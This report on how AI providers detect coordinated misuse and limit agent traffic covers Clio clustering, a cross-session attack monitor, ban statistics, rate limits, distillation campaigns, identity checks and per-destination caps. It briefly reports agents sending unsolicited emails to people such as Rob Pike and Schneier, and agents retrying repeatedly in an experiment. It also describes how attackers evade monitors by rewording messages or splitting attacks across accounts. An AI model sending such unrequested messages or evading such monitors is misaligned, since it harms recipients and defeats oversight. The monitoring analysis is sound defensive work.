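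In one run, staff noticed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Helping a website appear higher in search results is ordinary marketing, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that one operation was running them automatically to produce spam, and removed them.

Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt structure. Explicit content breaks the rules, and although Anthropic does not generally close an account for a single violation, it closed these because they were working together. In a third case, staff traced heavy traffic from several accounts to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

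Some of the abusive accounts varied the format of their messages enough to evade software that searches for matching text. Clio still grouped them, because it compares meanings. But similarity is only a reason to investigate, since a class given the same exercise could also produce a cluster of near-identical requests from many accounts.

Anthropic also runs Clio when staff do not know what to look for. After computer use launched, they clustered a large sample of sessions to refine their safeguards and find accounts to act against. In the political conversations they selected before the 2024 US elections, most of the activity they removed was prohibited general campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

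Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automatic filters that flag individual conversations. A model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was r = 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half the variation between clusters in the other.

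The clusters where the two measures disagreed were more informative. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They also flagged programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of explicit content, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

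This comparison shows where to look for errors, but not how many there are. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison would miss any mistake the model and the classifiers shared. Averages also tend to agree more closely than individual cases, so the correlation across clusters (r = 0.71) does not mean the two measures agree that well on a given conversation.

### Why most alarms can be false

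Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 accounts in a million are working together to cause harm. A detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The share of flagged accounts that are guilty is

(100 × 0.99) ÷ (100 × 0.99 + 999,900 × 0.005) ≈ 99 ÷ 5,099 ≈ 1.9%

So about 5,000 honest users appear on a list with 99 guilty ones. Improving the detection rate barely changes this, while cutting the false alarms changes it a great deal:

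| Detector | Guilty accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Catches all 100 guilty accounts | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| False alarms cut to 0.05% | 99 | 500 | 16.5% |
| False alarms cut to 0.005% | 99 | 50 | 66.4% |

Brown and colleagues faced the same problem with a prototype that looks for attacks spread over several accounts. Their system works while the agents are running, whereas Clio analyses a batch of past conversations. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score. The system then adds the request to the cluster with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close, which takes much less computing than regrouping every request each time. When enough suspicious requests from different sessions build up in a cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious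 ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid simulated attacks in ordinary agent traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the prototype caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while wrongly refusing between 2.4% and 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which read one conversation at a time, caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the prototype caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%, each wrongly refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. To catch 85%, the prototype had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the standard monitor had to refuse 9%.

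Looking across accounts therefore helps, and it also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But a false-alarm rate of 1.47% is high for live traffic. The larger test had up to 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, so the prototype would wrongly refuse about 400 conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. The imbalance would probably be worse for a large provider, where the harmful share of traffic is probably far below one in a hundred.

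### What people add

Grouping accounts by behaviour can make a weak detector much stronger. In the example of a million accounts, 100 honest accounts would set off an average of 0.5 false alarms, while the 100 guilty ones would set off 99. If the provider had already formed the groups, even ten alarms in a group of 100 would be very unlikely to come from chance.

That reasoning assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, and they usually are not. If a classifier mistakes one CV for an attempt to track someone, it will probably make the same mistake with the next. A cluster of 100 job-seekers could then set off dozens of alarms, much as a fraud ring would, and a provider that automatically banned whole clusters would ban all of them. Brown and colleagues saw a similar effect in tests of their prototype, where ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory and caused more false alarms.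 They changed the system to remove duplicates and rank the rest by how suspicious they were.

A person who opens the job-seekers' cluster can see the mistake in minutes. Reviewing clusters also takes much less time than reviewing accounts. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 5,099 flagged accounts would take about 850 hours. If the honest accounts fell into 50 clusters and the guilty ones into one, reviewing all 51 clusters at half an hour each would take about 26 hours.

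Anthropic takes no automatic action based only on Clio's clusters. Tamkin and colleagues say that doing so would risk punishing innocent users, and they treat the clusters as leads that need further checking. In the cases above, staff opened flagged conversations in a secure environment before they removed anyone. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and investigations to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its investigators disrupted in seven areas of harm over about eight months, and says that the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) likewise lists automated detection, user reports and human review.

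How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a flagged account is guilty, h the harm that an intervention would prevent if it is, and c the cost to the user if it is not. On average, intervening does more good than harm when

p × h > (1 − p) × c

At p = 1.9%, h must be about 50 times c. A delay of a few seconds could meet that test because it has almost no effect on an honest user. Closing an account that someone relies on for work would meet it only if the harm were very serious. It therefore makes sense to slow an account or question its user on weak evidence, and to close the account only on strong evidence. However, an agent can send thousands of messages while a case waits for human review.

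### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months. The figures here come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and two later editions of the second page, one from January 2026 and one from July 2026:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
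| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either change or say how it detected the accounts. The total covers several kinds of violation, which Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists as repeated breaches of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. The figures therefore do not show how many bans came from aggregate monitoring or how many of the accounts were running agents.

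People probably did not review most of these cases. At five minutes each, reviewing 11.4 million bans would take 950,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for 950 people. The careful review that Tamkin and colleagues describe for clusters can account for only a small part of enforcement on this scale.

We also can't tell from the appeals how often Anthropic bans the wrong person. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans in the latest period, but that share leaves out anyone who was wrongly banned and did not appeal. The 10.6% success rate for appeals may overstate the error rate, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers do. If it applied to every ban, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. Agence Europe reported European Commission figures that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions users contested over two years.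 The comparison is loose, because those decisions include removing posts as well as actions against accounts.

The number of bans is also a poor measure of the number of people behind them, because one operator can hold many accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that a single network reselling access to Claude had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that such networks send traffic through other companies' cloud platforms too, so closing accounts on Anthropic's API may not shut a network down.

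OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that its enforcement data cover only the European Union, count warnings as suspensions, and can include several actions for one piece of content.

Mistakes can also come from faults unrelated to a user's behaviour. In June 2026, an unspecified issue caused OpenAI to suspend some accounts incorrectly. OpenAI restored them in under three hours but still had to sort out some of the affected users' subscriptions and credits afterwards (Pulsetic, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts*, 2026).

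## Limits on each account

A per-account limit caps what one account, key or end user may do in a given period. A key is the secret code that a deployer's software sends with each request to show the provider which customer is calling. Unlike a ban, the limit requires no evidence of wrongdoing, so it also restrains accounts that nobody has reviewed yet.

### How a limit counts

Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company's API uses a rule called a token bucket. The bucket holds permits, which are unrelated to the text tokens a model reads. Each request spends one permit, and permits refill at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. When a request arrives, the software calculates

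permits available = min(capacity, permits left + rate × time elapsed)

where the time elapsed runs from the previous calculation. If at least one permit is available, the request goes through.

Suppose a bucket holds five permits and regains one per second. An agent that has been idle sends four bursts of requests:

| Time | Permits available | Requests sent | Requests allowed | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
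| 0 seconds | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 seconds | min(5, 1 + 1 × 2) = 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | min(5, 0 + 1 × 1) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | min(5, 0 + 1 × 17) = 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The 17-second pause would have added 17 permits, but the bucket holds only five. Capacity limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate limits the long-run average. Over any t seconds, the account can make at most capacity + rate × t requests, which here is 65 in a minute.

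A small bucket can make a limit stricter than it looks. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, so it can refuse requests sent in a short burst even if the account was idle for the rest of the minute.

A fixed window is simpler. It counts usage from zero and resets at set times. Anthropic's monthly spending caps work this way, so a customer that reaches its cap has to wait until the first day of the next month or ask for a higher cap. The weakness is that an agent can exceed the intended rate around a reset. Under a limit of 60 requests per minute, it could send 60 just before the minute ends and 60 more just after, or 120 in about a second.

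A sliding window avoids this by always counting the requests from the last 60 seconds. The exact version stores the time of every request. An approximate version uses less storage by keeping only two counts, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute, and assuming that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. Fifteen seconds into a new minute, the last 60 seconds include three quarters of the previous minute. If the agent has sent 20 requests in the current minute and sent 40 in the previous one, the estimate is 20 + 40 × 0.75 = 50.

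Software that goes over a limit receives an error, often with a number of seconds to wait before retrying. OpenAI advises developers to add a small random delay to that wait, so that many clients don't all retry at the same moment. Without the random delay, they could behave like the simulated agents that all moved from one server to the other at once.

### What providers count

Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and also caps monthly spending. The limits apply to an organisation, meaning the customer that holds the API account, and rise as it builds up a history of use. Anthropic lists these standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5:

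| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Spending per month, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2 million | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5 million | 1 million | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10 million | 2 million | $200,000 |

On the Start tier, the more powerful Claude Fable 5 models have the same request limit but a quarter of the token limits, presumably because they need more computing power.

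OpenAI counts requests and tokens by the minute or day, images by the minute and, for some streaming models, minutes of audio. An organisation moves up a tier automatically once it has bought enough credit. *OpenAI API Rate Limits* (Cable, 2026) lists per-minute limits on the main models of 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens for a new organisation on the Build tier, and 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens once it has bought $500 of credit.

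OpenAI also limits how fast traffic can grow. Under its rule of thumb, a customer already using 1 million input tokens per minute should increase that by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic takes about an hour and a half to grow tenfold. A customer that grows faster can receive errors even within its other limits.

Some limits cap how much unfinished work a customer can have. Anthropic lets a Start customer have up to 200,000 requests waiting in its queue for bulk jobs, and a Scale customer up to 500,000. For Managed Agents, its service for building and running agents, the published limit instead allows a customer to create 300 agents, sessions or other items per minute. Under that limit, a customer who started 300 sessions a minute, each lasting 20 minutes, would have 6,000 running at once.

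### Why the limits exist

Capacity and cost explain most of these rules. Anthropic says its limits are meant to mitigate misuse, manage capacity, prevent accidental overspending and share resources fairly. OpenAI's three reasons are protection against abuse, fair access and managing server load. But its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt it, which would harm OpenAI and its other customers. Anthropic's Evaluation tier has the clearest safety purpose. It starts some new customers below the standard limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

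Anthropic also counts tokens according to the computing work they require. When agents resend their conversation history, the provider can save work by using a cache, which stores material it has already processed. Input tokens read from the cache do not count towards the limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. This makes sense for managing computing power, but it is unrelated to how the agent affects others.

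The venue example shows how little these limits protect destinations. Each of the 40 deployers has 5,000 users that day. If every session takes ten requests, one for each tool call, a deployer makes 50,000 requests, or about 83 a minute over ten hours. That is only 2% of the request limit on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, so the venues would still receive all 600,000 messages.

### One request, a thousand emails

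A limit on requests to the model does not cap the number of actions an agent takes, because one request can lead to many actions. In a single response, a model can write a short program that emails everyone in a spreadsheet of 1,000 addresses. A limit of 100 requests a day would allow those emails but stop an agent that makes 1,000 requests while editing one file on its user's own computer.

Token counts and spending have the same problem. The program that sends the emails might be only a few hundred tokens long, whether the spreadsheet contains 10 addresses or 10,000.

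A better limit would count the actions themselves. The token bucket can do this if actions that affect more people or are harder to undo use more permits. An email might use one permit per recipient, and a purchase might use 20. If the bucket holds 50 permits, Priya's agent could send its three enquiries at once, while a mailing to 1,000 people would have to wait for approval or go out slowly. Somebody would have to set the number of permits for each action, and a newsletter with willing subscribers would need an exception.

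Whoever carries out the action is best placed to count it, because a provider that supplies only the model may not see how many emails a program sent. A company that makes both the model and a personal agent, as Meta does with Muse, can build a counter into the tool that sends messages or makes payments.

Deployers can do the same in their own products. OpenAI advises them to be cautious about offering bulk processing and automated social media posting, and to consider allowing these only for trusted customers. It also recommends a daily, weekly or monthly cap on each end user's usage, with a hard stop or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. These measures come closer to protecting outsiders than OpenAI's own limits do, but they are advice, and each deployer decides how to apply them.

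### Many users behind one key

OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and to projects within them, and states that they do not apply to individual users. Anthropic also sets its limits per organisation. If a deployer has 5,000 users, they therefore share one allowance, and the provider may be unable to tell them apart.

When an app's users all share one account, it is hard to act against one bad user. OpenAI says that if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, the organisation receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. One person's behaviour could therefore cut off everyone who uses the same app.

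To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that deployers attach a safety identifier to each request, a string that stays the same for each end user. The deployer can make one by hashing the user's email address, which means converting it to a string that is always the same for that address but is hard to reverse. Priya's requests would then all carry the same string, without her name or email address. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the identifiers also help a deployer trace abuse to an individual.

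If OpenAI suspects a user of a violation, it can delay responses while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident, it can block the user's identifier. Blocking currently applies to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry and is not a general cap on each user. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so mistaken blocks are hard to correct.

Anthropic has a similar optional field. Its software documentation says that the company may use the identifier to help detect abuse, and that the identifier must not contain a name, email address or phone number. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lets deployers decide whether to send identifiers, but explains that they help the company locate violations more precisely. It also suggests that deployers warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.

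In 2026 Anthropic began testing a fuller version, in which a deployer registers its customers and names the relevant one in each request. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* lists optional details such as the customer's country, hashed email address, account status and account opening date. The deployer can also mark a customer as a company to which it resells access to Claude, which is useful to know because such a company may have thousands of users of its own. But Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that Anthropic does not verify these details. A deployer can separately send a customer a link to a verification portal.

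Some deployers reach models through an intermediary. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how the web company forwards one identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, in the field each one uses. The identifier stays the same if Vercel switches the request to another provider.

The provider relies on deployers to send accurate identifiers. A careless deployer can leave them out, and a dishonest one can invent a new one for every request. If Priya uses three apps with different email addresses, she will have three identifiers that the provider can't easily connect. OpenAI and Vercel suggest using a session ID for people who haven't signed in, so someone could get a new identifier by starting a new session. OpenAI tells deployers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which leaves the problem for deployers to solve.

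### One operator, thousands of accounts

The opposite problem is one operator with many accounts, like the restaurant-table reseller. A per-account limit constrains such an operator's total activity only if accounts are hard to obtain.

The best-documented cases involve distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. It is a standard technique, but Anthropic forbids competitors from using Claude for it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly.

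A larger case followed within months. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) covered a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September the estimate had risen to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

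At that peak, each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. A programmer's coding agent could make as many requests in a few hours. To cut the peak by 90%, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about 86 exchanges a day, which would have stopped a lot of ordinary work. The operators could also have responded by opening more accounts. The combined pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. In the February cases, hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

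Anthropic responded in February with new classifiers for this kind of traffic and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudulent accounts used most. It also shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and began working to make Claude's outputs less useful for training a rival. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about such campaigns, as Music Business Worldwide noted, although Anthropic believes antitrust rules make this harder.

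The campaign attributed to Alibaba began about two months after Anthropic announced these measures and was more than nine times as large as the three earlier ones combined. The measures did not deter it. They may still have helped Anthropic find it, and nobody outside the company can tell how large it would have been without them.

### What identity checks would change

An account that requires only an email address costs almost nothing to replace. An identity check raises that cost. If each account had required a different person's passport, whoever ran the 3,500 accounts in the Alibaba case would have needed 3,500 passports.

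Anthropic has introduced identity verification for certain capabilities and as part of some routine and safety checks. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks individuals for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie taken with a phone. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. In its safety advice, OpenAI suggests options for deployers ranging from requiring a login to asking for a credit card or ID card, which it says reduces risk further.

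These checks shut out some honest people. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not expired documents, digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper IDs. That excludes anyone who has only a digital licence or is waiting for a replacement card, and probably many refugees. Someone without a camera phone may also fail the check. Others have the right documents but good reasons not to hand them over, such as needing to hide from a violent partner.

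When Anthropic introduced the identity checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic does not train models on them. It also says its staff can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anonymous credentials, which prove that someone is within a limit without revealing who they are, might reduce the need for such records.

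A provider that knows who its users are can also exclude them for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). With nationality records for every user, it could have kept the models running for Americans and excluded everyone else. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

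Limits that rise with an account's history are less intrusive than identity checks and still make a new account less useful. But if that history consists of spending, they favor people with more money. A well-funded operator can buy $500 of credit on each of many accounts, while a student with one honest account may stay on the lowest tier.

It seems reasonable to require identity checks only for users who want to take risky or large-scale actions. But a check confirms who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. Checking everyone also would not help the venues in the party example, because the 200,000 users are all real people with one account each.

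## Limits on what all of a provider's agents may do to one destination

A per-destination limit caps what all of a provider's agents together may do to one destination in a given period. If the provider in the party example let its agents send each venue a combined maximum of 40 messages a day, the venue's staff could answer them all in 80 minutes, no matter how many users wanted a party.

### How much load agents cause

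Most published figures for AI traffic combine agents with crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to train models or build search indexes. A crawler can usually be slowed down because nobody is waiting for an answer from it, but slowing down an agent delays the person whose task it is doing.

The best-known figures for bot traffic cover every kind of bot, including many that have nothing to do with AI. According to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). Thales, a French data-security company, put the share at 53%. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) uses "agent traffic" to mean all of Cloudflare's non-human traffic. But among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests were for AI training, and over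 36% came from crawlers with mixed purposes. In 2025, AI bots other than Google's main crawler made only 4.2% of page requests across Cloudflare's customers, according to Search Engine Journal.

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) separates agents from crawlers, using more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025. Agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year. It still made up less than 2% of AI-driven traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), while training crawlers made up about two thirds.

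It is unclear whether agent traffic has kept growing since. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) counted 17.7 billion "AI agent" requests in three months, up 45% on the previous quarter, but two Meta crawlers made 9.1 billion of them. Requests from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions, fell by 6%. Akamai, which delivers websites, saw agent traffic fall in nearly every industry after the shopping peak of late 2025. But the publisher network TollBit found that fetches to answer users' questions rose by about 33% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while training crawls fell by about 15%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. These findings may all be correct, because each company measures only its own customers' sites.

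All of these counts probably miss many agents. Some agents use real browsers, and TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) notes that they look like ordinary Chrome users in a site's logs. When *FP-Agent* (2026) compared ways of detecting seven AI browsing agents, Cloudflare's system detected only one. The paper's own method, which uses typing, scrolling and mouse movements, detected all seven.

The load from crawlers is much better documented. According to The Signpost (2025), bots cause 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. IETF's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains why their requests use more resources. People tend to read popular pages, and nearby servers keep copies of those. Crawlers also visit obscure pages, so their requests more often go to a main data centre. Counting requests therefore understates the load from crawlers.

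The best-documented flood of messages is at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% were worthless AI-written text, and only about 5% of the year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying for valid reports in January 2026 because there were too many bad ones, LWN reported.

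The reports then got much better, but they also became more frequent. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the reports were typically long and detailed, and that he was working more than ever. Better models will therefore not necessarily solve the problem, because someone still has to read the good reports. A limit on agents would apply to only some of these reports, because a person can have a model write one and then submit it by hand.

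The evidence about agents that send messages themselves is mostly anecdotal. Willison described how agents in the AI Village experiment, instructed to carry out random acts of kindness, sent unsolicited emails on Christmas Day 2025 to people including the programmer Rob Pike. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier reproduces two emails he received from agents and suspects that the models learned from their training data that he is someone to write to. If he is right, unrelated agents could email the same few experts without any of their users having chosen them.

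AI agents still make only a small share of calls to customer-service lines, but the number is rising quickly, according to the Greek outlet Newmoney, summarising a Business Insider report. An insurance worker in California told Business Insider that she gets several calls each shift from the same law firm's agent. Agents also wait on hold longer than people do. One that phoned a Volvo dealership for a Meta employee held for 15 minutes, according to Engadget. Queues on busy phone lines stay manageable partly because some callers hang up, so agents that stay on the line could make the wait longer for everyone.

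Avaya's *The Customer Agent Stampede* describes how a delivery delay might lead 10,000 agents to check on orders six times each in an hour, producing 60,000 requests. Avaya sells call-centre software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show how often such surges happen. For now, the case for per-destination limits is based more on how fast agents are spreading than on measured harm.

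### One counter for each destination

No provider appears to have published a design for limiting what all of its agents do to one destination, but engineers could build such a limit from standard parts. They could use the same kind of token bucket that limits an account, with one bucket per destination shared by all the provider's agents. Before an agent sends a message, the software that runs its tools would identify the destination and request a permit from that destination's bucket. The software would send the message only if a permit was available, and would return the permit if the message failed to send.

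Checking the count and using a permit must happen as a single step. Suppose a venue's limit is 40 messages, 39 have been sent, and two servers check the count at the same moment. Both see room for one more and send, so the venue receives 41. A database can prevent this by making the second server wait until the first has finished.

A large provider runs agents on many servers, which must all use the same count for each destination. The simplest solution is to keep every count in one central store. The venue example would require about 17 checks a second, which an ordinary computer could handle. Agents visit web pages far more often than they send messages, so for page visits the provider could divide the destinations among several machines, each keeping the full counts for its share.

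Alternatively, each server could have its own allowance. With 20 servers and a limit of 40, each could send two messages to a venue without checking with the others. But some servers would run out while others still had permits left. Letting servers borrow a few permits at a time from the central store would leave fewer unused.

The provider also has to decide what counts as one destination. Every obvious choice groups some things that should be separate and separates some that belong together:

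| Counter keyed by | Wrongly combines | Wrongly separates |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain | All the restaurants on one booking platform | A venue's own site and its page on a platform |
| Email address | Several venues that share a booking agency's inbox | A venue's bookings address and its general address |
| Phone number | Branches of a chain that share a switchboard | A venue's landline and its manager's mobile |
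| Owner | Twelve hotels with the same owner but separate staff | Independent venues that share one events office |

Ideally, the counter would track the scarce resource, which for a venue is the time of the person who answers enquiries. A provider could approximate this by checking several counters and sending a message only if all of them were below their limits. If each channel had only its own limit of 40, a venue with an email address, a web form and a phone line could receive 120 enquiries. The provider would need a directory like the ones behind online maps to know that all three belong to one business.

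When a destination reaches its limit, the software can refuse further messages, queue them, or answer them from information it already has. A refusal lets an agent try another destination. But if every agent learns that the same alternative still has room, they may all go there next, as the simulated agents did with the two servers.

A queue works well for a short burst, but it keeps growing if demand stays above the limit. At 40 messages a day, a venue's 1,500 enquiries would take 37.5 days to deliver, and some of the parties would be over by then. Reusing an answer avoids the wait, but only if another user has already asked the same question and the answer is still correct.

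### How a site can tell agents to slow down

A limit of forty messages a day might suit a small venue but would be far too low for a hotel chain. A provider can't know how much each destination can handle, but websites have standard ways to signal that they are receiving too many requests. A site can respond with the error code 429 and add a Retry-After header, a line in the response that gives the number of seconds to wait or the time to try again.

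Some sites also report how much of a quota is left, so that software can slow down before it gets an error. For example, OpenAI's API includes the number of requests and tokens remaining in its response headers.

If a site sends no quota, a provider can adjust its request rate by watching for errors, as search engines' crawlers have long done. A common approach is to cut the rate sharply when errors rise and then restore it slowly. Suppose a provider's agents send a site 800 requests a minute and the site begins to fail. The provider halves the rate to 400, sees more errors, and halves it again to 200. Once the errors stop, it raises the rate by 20 each minute, so it takes ten minutes to get back to 400. The quick cut gives the site a chance to recover, and the slow increase lets the provider find the site's capacity without overloading it again.

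When a site returns an error, only the agent that made the request receives it. If 5,000 agents are using the site, each might have to receive its own error before it slows down. The provider could instead record the error for that site and make all its agents wait before contacting it again. It would then have to release them gradually so that they don't all return at once.

OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a rule of this kind for outside services that developers connect to custom versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT slows its requests to a service that returns a certain number of 429 errors, or 500 errors (a general server failure), in a short time. OpenAI doesn't give the number or explain whether the slowdown applies to one user or to everyone. It also advises the services to set their own limits, which suggests that it expects them to do at least some of the limiting.

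Email and phone calls have no equivalent of the 429 code. A venue can set up an automatic reply asking people to write next week, but a model has to understand the reply, and the provider has to pass it on to its other agents. Many businesses hang up on calls from Meta's Muse, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. A provider could treat a rise in abandoned calls to one number as a sign to slow down, although a single dropped call means little.

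### Choosing which messages get through

A limit of 40 messages for each of the 400 venues would let through 16,000 of the 600,000 messages, or 2.7%, and somebody would have to decide which ones.

First come, first served is the easiest rule to run. Each venue receives a message every 24 seconds, so its 40 places would be gone in 16 minutes. They would go to people whose agents start early, perhaps on a schedule, rather than to people with the greatest need. Once users noticed this, they would set their agents to start when the count resets, and the venues would get the whole day's messages at once. Agents might also learn to try repeatedly, like the ones in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

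A lottery removes the advantage of being early. The provider could collect a day's requests and then draw users at random, allowing each winner one message. That would let 16,000 of the 200,000 users, or 8%, contact a venue. Drawing messages instead of users would reward people for sending more of them. Someone who sent three would have a 7.8% chance of getting at least one through, but someone who sent 30 would have a 56% chance. Even with a draw by user, a reseller with 500 accounts would get 500 entries. A lottery also makes everyone wait for the draw, so it suits events planned well in advance better than same-day bookings.

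The provider could give priority to the people who need the places most, such as someone planning a funeral for next week, but it would be hard to identify them. If agents can declare their own requests urgent, most of them will. LWN reported that Stenberg saw this with curl's security reports and complained to an audience that "every report is labeled critical". Facts that are harder to fake, such as the date of the event, would work better but would still miss much of what makes a request urgent. The provider could also sell priority, but it would then be charging for the venue's time without paying the venue.

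In a pooled enquiry, the provider asks each venue once on behalf of all its users. It could ask how many people the room holds, what it costs and which dates are free, then give the answers to all the agents. This would take 400 messages instead of 600,000, and every user would get an answer.

Pooling does not increase the number of parties the venues can host, however. With 200,000 parties and 400 venues, each venue would have to host an average of 500, which would take more than 16 months at one a day. Many users would see the same free Saturday and try to book it, and the venue's list of free dates would then be wrong. The provider would still need a lottery or some form of priority for booking requests. Pooling also works poorly for unusual questions, such as whether a venue can accommodate a guest's medical equipment.

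Even with these limits, it makes sense to pool the common questions first and save the 40 messages for requests that need an individual reply. Google already does something similar on a small scale by phoning businesses to check details such as their opening hours. It says these calls help it give accurate information to everyone who searches for the business. Google may take up to five business days to review a change, so this approach works for questions about opening hours but not for checking whether a room is free on Saturday.

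EFF, a digital-rights group, has suggested a similar arrangement for crawlers because so many of them collect the same pages for the same purpose. Dedicated data providers would supply the pages, so that AI companies wouldn't each have to visit every site.

### What providers have said they do

For web pages, the main documented control is the crawl delay. Site owners can publish instructions for bots in a file called robots.txt, and some include a Crawl-delay line to set a pace. A delay of 1 usually means one second between requests, or at most 86,400 requests a day. Anthropic says it respects this line "where appropriate" and is careful about how quickly it crawls the same domain, but it publishes no maximum rate. It asks owners who want to block its bots to do so on each subdomain, so it treats each one as a separate destination for this purpose.

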